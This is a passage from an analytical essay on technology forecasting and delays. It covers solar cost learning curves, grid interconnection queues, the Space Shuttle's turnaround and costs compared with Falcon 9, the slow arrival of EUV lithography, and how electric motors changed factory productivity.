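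If solar's price falls 18% with each doubling of cumulative production, the 2,330-fold fall between 1956 and 2013 would take about 39 doublings. Production could double that many times because it started from tiny quantities, such as the cells that powered the Vanguard I satellite in 1958. Nuclear reactors come in much larger units. Going from a single one-gigawatt reactor to the world's present capacity of 377 GW takes fewer than nine doublings, so even at solar's learning rate, the cost of reactors would have fallen only five- or sixfold.

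### Forecasts built from past trends

Farmer and Lafond tested whether a forecaster could have predicted such declines without knowing anything about the technology. They used a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ the average yearly change and n a random shock. In a random walk, the cost continues from wherever the last shock left it, so errors accumulate, whereas in an ordinary trend line a bad year has no effect on the next. Their forecast for τ years ahead was the latest value of y plus τ times the average yearly change over the previous m years. The expected squared error grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where the second term arises because the trend is itself an estimate. With five years of past changes, this expression equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for one ten years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the expected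 squared error, so it is five times as large for the ten-year forecast.

They then made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, from many past dates, using only the data available at each date. The errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula predicts, once they allowed for good and bad years tending to cluster. They found no significant bias towards optimism or pessimism in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though there was less data.

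The method predicted that solar module prices would keep falling by about 10% a year, and it gave only a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity. This greatly limits the test, because they made the selection using the full cost record, which nobody has when a technology is new. The results therefore suggest that an established decline in cost tends to continue, but they are little help in predicting whether a new technology's costs will start to fall. Many of the remaining 53 were also industrial chemicals, with price records that stop in the early 1970s.

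Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared models of this kind with expert judgement. For six energy technologies, they made forecasts using only what people knew at various past dates, then checked them against 2019 costs. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' central estimates were closer. But both underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because new policies and markets had changed the whole energy sector.

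Wind power forecasts followed a similar pattern. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that experts in 2020 expected costs for 2050 to be about half what experts had predicted five years earlier. However, six energy technologies over a period of generous support are a narrow sample, and Farmer and Lafond's broader collection does not show the same pessimism.

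Way and colleagues used a learning curve that includes random shocks to predict the costs of solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that use electricity to make hydrogen). Most later costs fell within the predicted ranges, except for electrolysers, which had a short and erratic record. They also point to a 2010 forecast, based on a simple learning curve, that came far closer to solar's 2020 cost than any of the IEA's or the climate modellers' projections.

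The test used the amounts of each technology that people actually installed, so it checked whether a forecaster who knows future production can predict the cost, which is easier than predicting both. A forecaster who combined the right learning rate with the IEA's projected installations would still have overestimated the cost of solar.

### From cheap modules to slow connections

The IEA has since become much more optimistic. In its 2024 outlook, it projects that solar output will quadruple by 2030 and that solar will become the world's largest source of electricity by 2033 (Evans and Viisainen 2024, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*). To meet such projections, developers have to connect plants to a grid as well as buy modules. Farmer and Lafond had already noted that the other costs of a solar installation were falling more slowly than module prices.

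In the United States, a developer who wants to connect a large power plant to the grid has to join a queue. The grid operator studies the request and may require new transmission equipment. The plant can connect only after the two sides sign an interconnection agreement. The July 2026 edition of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's queue data, reported by the American Public Power Association, shows that projects totaling 2,061 GW were waiting at the end of 2025. Solar accounted for 773 GW, almost twice the solar capacity installed worldwide by 2017, and storage for another 749 GW.

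Cheaper modules do not shorten the wait to connect to the grid. In 2025, the median time from interconnection request to agreement was well over three years. In the regions that have data, the median time from request to commercial operation was more than five years.

Most of the waiting projects will probably never operate. By the end of 2025, only 13% of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2020 was running, and developers had withdrawn 75%. At the same completion rate, the present queue would yield about 270 GW. Grid problems explain only part of the low completion rate, because a project also needs land, permits, equipment, finance and a buyer for its electricity, and some developers file requests mainly to keep open the option of building on a site. But more than 40% of projects withdraw even after signing an agreement, when much of the waiting is over. The figures cover every kind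 of power plant. Gas developers face the queue too, and their requests rose by 86% in 2025.

The queue peaked at nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 and has begun to shrink. The federal regulator adopted major reforms in 2023, and four of the large grid operators signed agreements for a record amount of capacity in 2025. Many operators are also adopting automation and AI software to speed up their studies. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by Interconnection.fyi, the data company that works with the laboratory, puts the queue at 1,919 GW at the end of June 2026 and reports shorter timelines. But developers withdrew 245 GW of requests in the first half of 2026 and added 224 GW, so a smaller queue does not necessarily mean that more plants are opening. The laboratory considers it too early to judge the reforms.

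## The Space Shuttle and the reusable rockets that followed

The Space Shuttle's orbiter was a winged spacecraft that took off on rockets and landed on a runway. NASA flew Shuttles 135 times between 1981 and 2011. The first one reached orbit about three years later than NASA had planned in 1972, a modest delay compared with those in nuclear power. The larger problem was that NASA could not prepare an orbiter for its next flight quickly or cheaply. Over thirty years, the Shuttle flew roughly a tenth as often as the most ambitious official plans had assumed.

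### The plan of the early 1970s

Some early hopes were extravagant. In 1970 Max Hunter of the aircraft maker Lockheed proposed 95 flights a year at about $350,000 each, according to the National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision*. NASA's fact sheet *Space Shuttle* (1972) gave more moderate figures of 30 to 40 missions a year, at $7.7 million a launch with liquid-fuelled boosters or $10–13 million with solid-fuelled ones. NASA chose solid boosters, so the often-cited $10.5 million is within the fact sheet's range.

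The often-cited figure of 60 flights a year also matches the plan. *Space Shuttle Operations and Infrastructure* (McCleskey, 2005), a NASA study of the work on the ground, reports a plan for 40 launches a year from Florida and 20 from California, with about two weeks to prepare each one. The 160 hours sometimes given for this turnaround may be the same target in working time, since two eight-hour shifts a day, five days a week, come to 160 hours in two weeks.

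NASA needed frequent flights to justify the cost of development. It commissioned an economic study from the consulting firm Mathematica. *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System* (Heiss and Morgenstern, 1972) examined programmes of 514 and 624 flights between 1979 and 1990, or 43 and 52 a year. It found that, at a discount rate of 10%, the Shuttle would break even at 25 to 30 flights a year. Much of the benefit would come from satellites, which crews could bring back for repair and reuse. For about 500 missions, NASA expected to save $5.2 billion on launches and $7.2 billion on the satellites and other payloads.

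Government auditors soon questioned these numbers. GAO's *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973) reports that NASA raised its planned total from 581 flights to 779 in just over a year, while its estimate of the savings rose from $5.2 billion to $16 billion. The auditors had time to examine only the 581-flight plan in detail. After discounting at 10%, they put the cost through 1990 at $14.4 billion with the Shuttle and $13.4 billion with a new family of single-use rockets. They also noted that NASA expected to need fewer people to launch a Shuttle than the smaller, uncrewed Titan IIIC, and they thought NASA's assumptions about launch and maintenance were optimistic.

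By the end of 1990 the Shuttle had flown fewer than 40 times. Its busiest year was 1985, with nine flights, according to the yearly figures in *Space Shuttle Costs* (Pielke, 2011). The best rate it sustained was seven or eight a year in the mid-1990s, less than a third of the break-even rate.

### The work between two flights

The work began on the runway. *Orbiter Ground Turnaround*, a NASA description of the process, puts the team supporting a landing at about 160 people. The first to approach the orbiter wore sealed suits to protect them from toxic chemicals and tested the air for explosive gas. If propellant was leaking, a truck with a large fan dispersed it. Towing to the processing hangar normally began within four hours of landing, according to NASA's account of work on the orbiter Discovery.

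In the hangar, technicians checked the heat protection, which included more than 20,000 ceramic tiles on the early orbiters. The tiles kept the aluminium body from overheating during re-entry. Many were shaped to fit only one place, so technicians could not replace them with standard tiles when they were damaged.

Technicians also inspected the three main engines, which had to survive high pressures and extreme temperatures on every mission. According to McCleskey, they routinely removed and refitted these engines, the robotic arm, and the pods that held the smaller manoeuvring engines. The smaller engines used poisonous propellants that ignited on contact with each other. Other people had to stop work and keep away while specialists in protective suits handled these chemicals.

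Inspection often led to more work. McCleskey analysed eight turnarounds and treated unplanned troubleshooting and repair as a separate category. Technicians found worn wiring, for example, and had to examine parts of one orbiter's propulsion system with fibre optics. They also replaced limited-life components, including filters and drying agents that protected the spaces between window panes. Many of these jobs were in the orbiter's rear compartment, where there was little room for more workers.

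Meanwhile, other teams prepared the rest of the vehicle. Ships recovered the two solid boosters from the ocean, and a contractor cleaned their casings and refilled them. Workers then stacked the booster segments, attached a new external fuel tank, and joined the orbiter to it. A tracked vehicle carried the assembled Shuttle to the launch pad, where crews often installed the cargo and did further hazardous work. The launch platform also needed repair and sandblasting.

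Workers could do some of these jobs at the same time, but they could not finish stacking until the orbiter left the hangar. A problem with the orbiter could therefore delay the launch even when the boosters and tank were ready. The shortest time from an orbiter's landing to its next launch was about seven weeks, which Atlantis achieved in late 1985. In the mid-1990s NASA had four orbiters and flew seven or eight flights a year, so each orbiter flew about once every six months. In 1973 NASA had told the auditors that three orbiters could handle 581 flights over 12 years, which would have required each to fly about every three weeks.

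NASA knew early that this work would be difficult. At an October 1969 symposium on the Shuttle, speakers discussed three critical areas of development, including a checkout system that would let the crew operate without major ground support and keep maintenance cheap. The passage that the National Space Society reproduces suggests that this system might be harder to develop than the other two areas.

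### Fixed costs and few flights

Most of the people who prepared the Shuttle remained on the payroll whether it flew or not. The average cost of a flight was therefore

cost per flight = F/n + m

Here F is the fixed cost for a year, n is the number of flights that year, and m is the marginal cost, the extra spending for one more flight.

GAO's *Space Transportation* (1993) gives NASA's estimates for fiscal year 1993 as $413.5 million for the average cost and $44.4 million for the marginal cost. The difference, about $369 million, is the fixed cost per flight. If NASA divided its costs among eight flights, F was about $2.95 billion. With the same fixed cost, other flight rates would give these results:

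| Flights a year | Fixed cost per flight ($ million) | Marginal cost ($ million) | Total per flight ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 738 | 44 | 783 |
| 8 | 369 | 44 | 414 |
| 24 | 123 | 44 | 167 |
| 60 | 49 | 44 | 94 |

The last two totals are too low because, according to GAO, the fixed costs covered only eight or nine flights a year. NASA would have needed more staff, hangars and orbiters to fly 24 or 60 times. At the other extreme, NASA flew no missions in 2004 because it had grounded the fleet after an accident, but Pielke's table still shows spending of $5 billion in 2010 dollars.

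The 1993 average also omits $30.2 billion that NASA had already spent on development. Pielke and his colleague Radford Byerly counted development, upgrades and operations, and put the programme's total cost through 2010 at more than $192 billion in 2010 dollars, or about $1.5 billion per launch. The average is about $1.2 billion if only spending from 1982 onwards is counted.

The Shuttle's marginal cost per launch was close to the original plan after adjusting for inflation. By the price index Pielke uses, NASA's 1972 estimate of $10–13 million per launch equals roughly $45–55 million in 2010 dollars, and the 1993 marginal cost equals about $63 million. NASA's large error was therefore in estimating how many people and facilities it would need all year and how many flights would share their cost.

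Weak demand may explain part of the low flight rate. Staats, the head of the GAO, doubted in *Space Transportation System* (1977) that space activity would double as NASA predicted. After the orbiter Challenger broke up during launch in 1986, the US government moved most commercial satellites to other rockets. But more customers could not have raised the rate far above nine flights a year without a much larger ground operation. In the early 1990s NASA planned up to ten missions a year but never flew more than eight, according to GAO's *Space Shuttle*.

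Forecasts improved once there was a record to use. In 1992 Pielke and Byerly used eight years of actual flights and costs to project the next two decades. They expected eight flights a year at about $800 million each, but NASA averaged 4.7 a year at about $1 billion each. They had still overestimated the flight rate, but they had also overestimated NASA's annual spending. These errors partly cancelled out, and the actual cost per flight fell in the middle of their range of uncertainty.

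### Budget limits and schedule pressure

NASA originally wanted two fully reusable stages, both with crews. Heiss and Morgenstern reported that this version would cost $12.8 billion to develop and equip, including a small space tug and launch sites, but only $4.6 million per flight. In 1971 the White House budget office proposed a limit on NASA's total spending. George Low, a senior NASA official, responded with a plan to spend no more than $1 billion a year on the Shuttle. The National Space Society explains that this was enough for an orbiter but not for a booster as well.

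NASA then moved the orbiter's main fuel supply into an external tank that it would discard on every flight, and replaced the crewed booster with simpler rockets. Heiss and Morgenstern put the initial cost of this type of Shuttle at about $7.5 billion. They pointed out that most such savings in development led to higher operating costs later.

This compromise probably made the Shuttle more expensive to operate, but it was reasonable given the estimates at the time. The highest estimate for a launch with solid boosters was $13 million, and a fully reusable Shuttle would have saved $8.4 million of that. Over 514 flights, the savings would have been $4.3 billion, less than the extra $5.3 billion needed up front. Over 135 flights, they would have been $1.1 billion. But the estimates were far too low, so they can't show what a fully reusable Shuttle would have cost.

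Annual spending limits also delayed development. Staats reports that NASA extended the schedule twice, by 13 to 15 months in total, to stay within them. The delays raised costs and used up money reserved for technical problems. To compensate, NASA postponed, reduced or cancelled major tests, which increased the risk of more delays.

The orbiter Columbia broke up during re-entry in 2003, after foam from the external tank had damaged its wing at launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined the budget and the schedule, and found that managers had been under pressure to meet a February 2004 date for a space station component. It traced many of the Shuttle's shortcomings to compromises made in the early 1970s, but it considered NASA's greatest compromise to be the promise of a vehicle that could fly many missions a year, almost on demand.

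### Falcon 9

Frequent launches do not require reusable rockets. Germany launched 3,172 armed, single-use V-2s in the last eight months of the Second World War. The V-2s did not reach orbit, but they show that a factory can supply rockets quickly if demand is high enough. Reuse therefore helps only if refurbishing a rocket is easier than building a new one.

SpaceX's Falcon 9 has come much closer to the launch rate NASA once planned for the Shuttle. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018, after about eight years of service, and 582 times by 1 January 2026, according to Brooks (2026) in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Brooks describes this as sustained growth of 38% a year, which fits the growth of the cumulative total but not necessarily that of annual launches. Falcon 9 averaged about six launches a year before 2018 and 67 a year from 2018 to 2025, more than the 60 planned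 for the Shuttle.

SpaceX's reusable Falcon 9 booster, the rocket's first stage, has an easier flight than the Shuttle orbiter did. On a typical satellite launch, it separates at a little over 2 kilometres per second and then lands under its own power, whereas an orbiter returned at nearly 8 kilometres per second. Since kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, each kilogram of it has less than a tenth as much energy to lose, so the booster needs no complete covering of heat-resistant tiles. It also has no crew cabin, wings or robotic arm to inspect, and it steers in space with nitrogen gas instead of poisonous propellants.

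The second stage, which does reach orbital speed, flies only once. SpaceX pays for a new one on every mission but avoids its most difficult refurbishment job. It also has a reason to keep its factory running, because both stages use a similar engine and each booster needs nine. SpaceX can build improvements into the next rocket, as solar manufacturers do with the next batch of modules. NASA had only a few orbiters and carried people on every flight, so it had far fewer chances to experiment.

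SpaceX could also learn to recover boosters without risking the customer's satellite, because landing attempts came after the booster had finished its part of the mission. Engineers inspected the returned boosters and changed the design. When Brooks made his original forecasts at the start of 2018, only five launches had used a previously flown booster. That year SpaceX introduced a version designed to fly many times with little work between missions. NASA had considered a loosely similar approach in 1972, an uncrewed booster that would burn kerosene and liquid oxygen and come down by parachute for reuse.

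Finally, SpaceX created much of its own demand. About half of all Falcon 9 launches have carried satellites for Starlink, the company's internet service. Even without those missions, Falcon 9 would have averaged roughly 30 launches a year from 2018 to 2025, about five times its earlier average. Some of the demand from Starlink also depended on reuse, because cheaper and more frequent launches made a network of thousands of satellites more practical.

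Brooks counts launches rather than costs, so his figures do not show how much SpaceX saves by refurbishing a booster. They do show that refurbishment no longer limits the system to a handful of flights a year. Brooks, who is usually sceptical of fast timetables, admits that he did not foresee so many launches.

### Starship

SpaceX is trying to recover both stages of its next rocket, Starship. The upper stage must therefore survive re-entry from orbital speed and then be fit to fly again, a problem that the Shuttle faced and Falcon 9 avoids. Like the Shuttle, Starship's upper stage relies on heat-resistant tiles.

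In September 2017 Musk aimed to land the first cargo ships on Mars in 2022 and send people in 2024. According to Brooks, Starship had still not entered orbit at the start of 2026, after several test flights. Brooks's own predictions for the rocket were more cautious than Musk's but also proved too optimistic. Turnaround work and limited demand kept the Shuttle's flight rate low, but they are not yet what is delaying Starship, because SpaceX still has to show that the complete system can reach orbit and return.

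## Extreme-ultraviolet lithography: a chip-making tool years behind its schedule

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography now prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. It reached volume production in 2019, about 13 years later than predicted by the engineer who started the programme at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines. Chips kept improving in the meantime. Chipmakers had an older method to use, just as satellite owners could use other rockets instead of the Space Shuttle.

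### How the machine works

Lithography prints circuits with light. A machine shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and projects a shrunken image of the pattern onto a silicon disc called a wafer. The light changes a coating on the wafer called the resist, which lets the factory etch the pattern into the material below. Chipmakers repeat this dozens of times to build a chip.

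Fomenkov (2019), in *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, gives the usual formula for the finest detail a machine can print:

smallest feature = k₁ · λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. The factor k₁ depends on the rest of the process and is typically 0.3 to 0.4. It cannot go below 0.25. The older machines use deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) and have a practical aperture limit of about 0.9 in air. With k₁ at 0.3, they can print features of 64 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so with the same k₁, EUV machines can print features of about 12 nm, even with a much smaller aperture of 0.33.

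Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors absorb almost a third of the light. After ten reflections at 67% each, about 2% of the light is left (0.67¹⁰), according to Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues (2017) in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*.

The EUV light comes from molten tin. A generator fires 50,000 tin droplets a second, each about 30 micrometres across, into a vacuum. A weak laser pulse spreads each droplet into a wider target, and a strong one turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light, which a curved mirror collects. More than 20 kilowatts of laser power produce 200 watts of usable EUV light.

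### Twenty-two years from consortium to product

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented the first extreme-ultraviolet lithography images in 1986 to an audience that doubted he had made them. That year, reviewers rejected an American proposal partly because they thought nobody would ever need features as small as 100 nm in silicon chips. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) describes both episodes. By the early 1990s, American laboratories had a system with a laser-made plasma as its light source.

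The US government then cut its funding, and in 1997 Intel and other chipmakers formed a consortium, EUV LLC, which paid the national laboratories $250 million to continue. Under the industry's official roadmap, factories would need a new kind of lithography in 2005, and the consortium aimed to have a factory-ready machine in 2004. According to Nanowerk (2014), the industry expected to use EUV for its 65 nm generation of chips, around 2005–06. (Names like "65 nm" label successive manufacturing processes and do not measure any single feature.) Jos Benschop, who started ASML's programme in 1997, predicted volume production in 2006.

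The 2005 date was an estimate of when the old method would stop working, not of how long the new one would take to develop. The consortium's target of 2004 conveniently fitted that date. In the mid-2000s ASML and its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, promised production-ready machines by 2009. Farrar (2012), who worked for Cymer, an American maker of EUV light sources, expected volume use "within the next few years". *Why EUV is so difficult*, by Semiconductor Engineering, reported that EUV was expected in 2018 or 2019. This proved correct, but ASML was already making progress with the light source when the article was published.

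Some pessimists were also wrong. In 2005 a conference speaker predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV. Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011, but Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, shipped the first EUV-made products in 2019.

### A light source twenty times too weak

ASML had expected the mirrors to be the hardest part. Once the German firm Zeiss showed that it could make them, the light source became the bottleneck, according to ASML's own history, *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022). Benschop recalls customers comparing the source power ASML had promised with what it had delivered.

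Fomenkov and colleagues calculate that a machine needs more than 200 watts from the source to print 100 wafers an hour. The table compares that with the power achieved each year. The 2012 figure comes from Farrar, La Fontaine and colleagues in *Advances in EUV light sources* (2012), the 2017 figure from Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017), and the 2019 figure from Fomenkov's slides.

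| Year | Source power (watts) | Share of 200 watts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 10 | 5% | at chipmakers |
| 2012 | 20 | 10% | at chipmakers |
| 2013 | 50 | 25% | in development |
| 2014 | over 40 | 20% | first machines of a new model |
| 2017 | 210 | 105% | demonstrated |
| 2019 | 250 | 125% | at chipmakers, in volume production |

The power of the light source at chipmakers' sites therefore rose 25-fold in eight years, doubling about every 21 months. Engineers improved the source quickly, but they had started with a twentieth of the power they needed.

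The output of the source is proportional to the laser power that hits the tin, the share of it that becomes EUV light, and the share not held in reserve to keep every exposure equally bright. In 2011 these were about 8 kilowatts, 0.8% and 55%, which multiply to 35 watts. The development machines of 2013 had 12 kilowatts, 2.5% and 70%, which multiply to 210 watts. This sixfold increase is close to the fivefold increase in measured power. The measured figures are lower because the collecting mirror and the gas around it lose much of the light. The share converted to EUV light improved the most, mainly because engineers had added the weak first pulse that spreads out the droplet.

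Weak light sources made each wafer expensive to expose. According to AnandTech's *EUV Lithography Makes Good Progress, Still Not Ready for Prime Time*, they had limited EUV machines to about 500 wafers a day. ASML's first pre-production model cost $120 million in 2010. If a chipmaker spreads that price over five years and prints 500 wafers a day, the machine alone costs about $130 per exposure. A 250-watt source made 125 wafers an hour possible. At that rate, with the machine running 85% of the time, the cost falls to about $26.

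### Masks, resist and uptime

A strong light source was useful only if the other parts of the process were ready. The resist affected how strong the source had to be, because a resist that needs twice as much light takes about twice as long to expose. Developers had once specified 115 watts for 100 wafers an hour, but raised the figure as it became clear that resists would need more light. More sensitive resists also tended to produce rougher lines. In results that Fomenkov presents, the best resist of 2017 needed 21 millijoules per square centimetre and left a roughness of 5.5 nm, while the best of 2019 left 3.5 nm but needed 37 millijoules. ASML quotes its machines' speeds at 20 millijoules, so a factory using the smoother resist would print fewer wafers than advertised.

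Masks also had to stay clean, because a particle on the mask can print the same defect on chip after chip. Chipmakers usually protect masks with a thin transparent film, but an EUV mask reflects light, so the light has to cross the film twice. ASML's 2018 film let through 83% of the light on each pass, or 69% in total. The alternative was to keep the inside of the machine clean enough to work without a film. By 2019 ASML had reduced contamination to about one particle per 10,000 wafers.

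The machines also broke down too often. *Light sources for EUV lithography at the 22-nm node and beyond* (Fomenkov, Brown and colleagues, 2012) reported that the light sources at chipmakers' sites were available about 70% of the time in 2012. Tin from the plasma damaged the collecting mirror, and the droplet generators were unreliable. Availability had passed 85% by 2019, and *Performance and availability of EUV Sources in high volume manufacturing* (Brandt, Graham and Fomenkov, 2021) put it at 92% two years later.

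Some of this work could go on while the source was still weak. Chipmakers used the 10-watt machines to develop their manufacturing processes five to seven years before they had machines suitable for production. Benschop says customers still needed one or two generations of chips to learn how to use the technology fully. Without the early machines, much of that learning would have started only after the source was ready, lengthening the critical path.

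### How chipmakers managed without it

In the late 1990s, experts widely believed that 193 nm light could not print features much smaller than 100 nm. Many expected 157 nm light to fill the gap until EUV was ready. Chipmakers instead kept 193 nm light and put water between the last lens and the wafer. This technique, called immersion, raises the numerical aperture to about 1.35, which cuts the smallest feature in the earlier calculation from 64 nm to 43 nm.

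Chipmakers then began to print a single layer in several passes. One exposure can print every second line of a dense pattern, and another can fill the gaps. For simple parallel lines, two passes could in principle reduce 43 nm to about 21 nm, and four passes to about 11 nm, slightly finer than a single EUV exposure can print. But each pass must line up with the others to within a few nanometres, and the extra processing adds cost and opportunities for defects.

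VerWey reports ASML's estimate that a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with deep-ultraviolet light and nine with EUV. The 25 extra steps were worthwhile while EUV machines were slow. At AnandTech's figure of 175 to 275 wafers an hour for deep-ultraviolet machines, 34 steps take 7 to 12 minutes of machine time per wafer. Nine EUV steps took about 26 minutes at 500 wafers a day, but take about 4 at 125 wafers an hour. The comparison is rough because only the daily figure includes stoppages. EUV machines also cost more, so a chipmaker might not switch as soon as the times were equal.

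There are fewer public estimates of the extra cost in money. According to Fomenkov's slides, ASML's next generation of EUV machines will cut costs by more than half compared with repeated patterning, and shorten the production time for the most demanding layers by a factor of three to six. If so, repeated patterning costs more than twice as much as doing the same work with the new machines. ASML has a commercial interest in this comparison, although it also sells the machines used for repeated patterning.

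Repeated patterning had no fixed point at which it would stop working, but each new generation needed more passes and more exact alignment. In 2017, Fomenkov and colleagues reported that manufacturers planned to switch to EUV at the 7 nm generation. Deep-ultraviolet machines could still make 7 nm chips, so the limit was mainly economic at that point. Chinese chipmakers must still use the older machines because the Dutch government does not let them buy EUV machines. VerWey describes firms without EUV as settling for "second-best chips".

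The delay to EUV therefore slowed chip progress only to the extent that immersion and repeated patterning were worse than EUV. VerWey concludes that Moore's law continued despite the delay, though the older method was slower and used more resources. Forecasters had been too optimistic about the new machine and too pessimistic about the old one, and the two errors partly cancelled out for chip progress overall.

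The success of the older method also contributed to the delay, because it had made EUV less urgent by the early 2000s. After the dot-com crash, many chip companies also had little money for research. Intel kept paying for some of the work, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed about $6 billion to ASML in return for shares and continued development. The industry might have spent that money sooner if immersion had failed, so engineering difficulty does not explain all of the 13 years.

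### Machines for the AI boom

ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. It recorded sales of 48 in 2025, up from 44 in 2024, according to the *Financial performance* chapter of its annual report. In 2022 it was trying to increase production from 40 machines a year to about 60, and its factory manager considered suppliers the main difficulty. ASML (2026) puts capacity for 2026 at about 65 standard EUV machines, and the company plans 30% more for 2027. A further 30% in 2028 would bring capacity to about 110 machines a year.

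The machines are hard to make quickly. Each has about 100,000 parts from around 5,000 suppliers. *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year* (Jacobs) reports that assembly takes months, that one missing component can halt it, and that ASML has trouble finding enough workers in the Netherlands. In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that suppliers, including Zeiss, were not the limiting factor. ASML is trying to shorten assembly times in its cleanrooms, but the first phase of its new Dutch campus will not open until 2029. *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026) reports a lead time of more than a year for ASML's advanced machines.

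ASML can also increase the supply of chips by making each machine faster. A model due in early 2027 will process 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). If all 110 standard machines ASML builds in 2028 are that fast, they will add about 1.9 times as much wafer capacity as the 65 built in 2026. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in use. In February 2026 it demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, and van Gerven's *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (2026) concludes that source power will no longer limit throughput.

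The next generation of EUV machines, called high-NA, increases the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which reduces the smallest feature they can print from about 13 nm to 8 nm. In 2022 ASML expected customers to use them in volume production in 2025. Intel shipped the first product made in volume with them in 2026, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), but used them for only some layers of some processors. Samsung plans to start mass production with them in 2028 and TSMC by about 2030. High-NA machines cost about $400 million each, and chipmakers can delay buying them because existing EUV machines work well enough.

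Recent sources disagree about whether EUV machines limit the supply of AI chips. Fouquet told shareholders in April 2026 that ASML would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means", but in October he acknowledged that supply would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. An investor who holds ASML shares told Khaleej Times that "ASML itself is now the bottleneck". TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, said in July that it did not expect a lack of equipment to constrain its expansion. Both accounts could be accurate if TSMC has already secured its machines and smaller customers have not. Orders may also overstate the shortage, because chipmakers that fear one have a reason to order early, but ASML now asks for down payments large enough to discourage cancellations. Chipmakers also need finished cleanrooms and enough electricity to run the machines.

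## Electric motors in factories: decades between invention and productivity

American manufacturers began driving machines with electric motors in about 1883, and by 1929 motors supplied 78% of the power for factory machinery. But manufacturing productivity grew slowly until about 1920, then rose faster than at any time in the previous forty years. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), where he used it to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. He argued that owners gained little from electricity until they rebuilt their factories, and that rebuilding did not pay while the old ones still worked. Chipmakers made a similar calculation when they kept their older machines while EUV was slow.

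### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use. If the engine or a main shaft broke down, a whole room or the entire factory stopped.

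At first, factory owners used electricity only to replace the steam engine. Electricity let a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, use power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor did not change. One motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500, through shafts and belts as before.

In the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors, which turned an average of about 120 feet of shafting each. With this "group drive", a manager could stop one workshop without stopping the others, and could put workshops in separate wings.

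Finally, manufacturers put a motor on each machine, which engineers called unit drive. They could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Removing the overhead shafts made room for cranes and better lighting, and a breakdown stopped only one machine. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that firms could build single-storey factories with lighter walls, because the building no longer had to support heavy shafting.

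Devine reports that group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel made up only 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total. The gain in output mattered far more. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, summarised reports from manufacturers that electric drive had often raised output by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. These reports came from meetings of technical societies, where early enthusiasts were probably overrepresented, so the average factory may have gained less.

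### Electricity's share and the rise in productivity

The figures below come from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The two productivity columns are indexes, with 1879 as 100.

| Year | Electricity's share of power for driving machines | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
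| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by about 1.2% a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.6% a year in the following decade. Output per unit of capital fell for forty years, then rose by half over the next ten. David and Wright's measure, total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined), grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause.

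### What had to change first

Some engineers saw the promise of unit drive early. In 1904 one of them, G. S. Dunn, was confident that manufacturers would soon use it for even very small machines. He was right that it would spread, but probably more than a decade too early, since Devine's evidence suggests that unit drive did not become the most common form of electric drive until after the First World War. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric still found it hard to say whether group or unit drive was better without knowing all the details of a factory.

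The machines were one obstacle, because toolmakers had designed them for belts. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models for unit drive. A 1928 textbook still described motors built into machine tools as only a trend.

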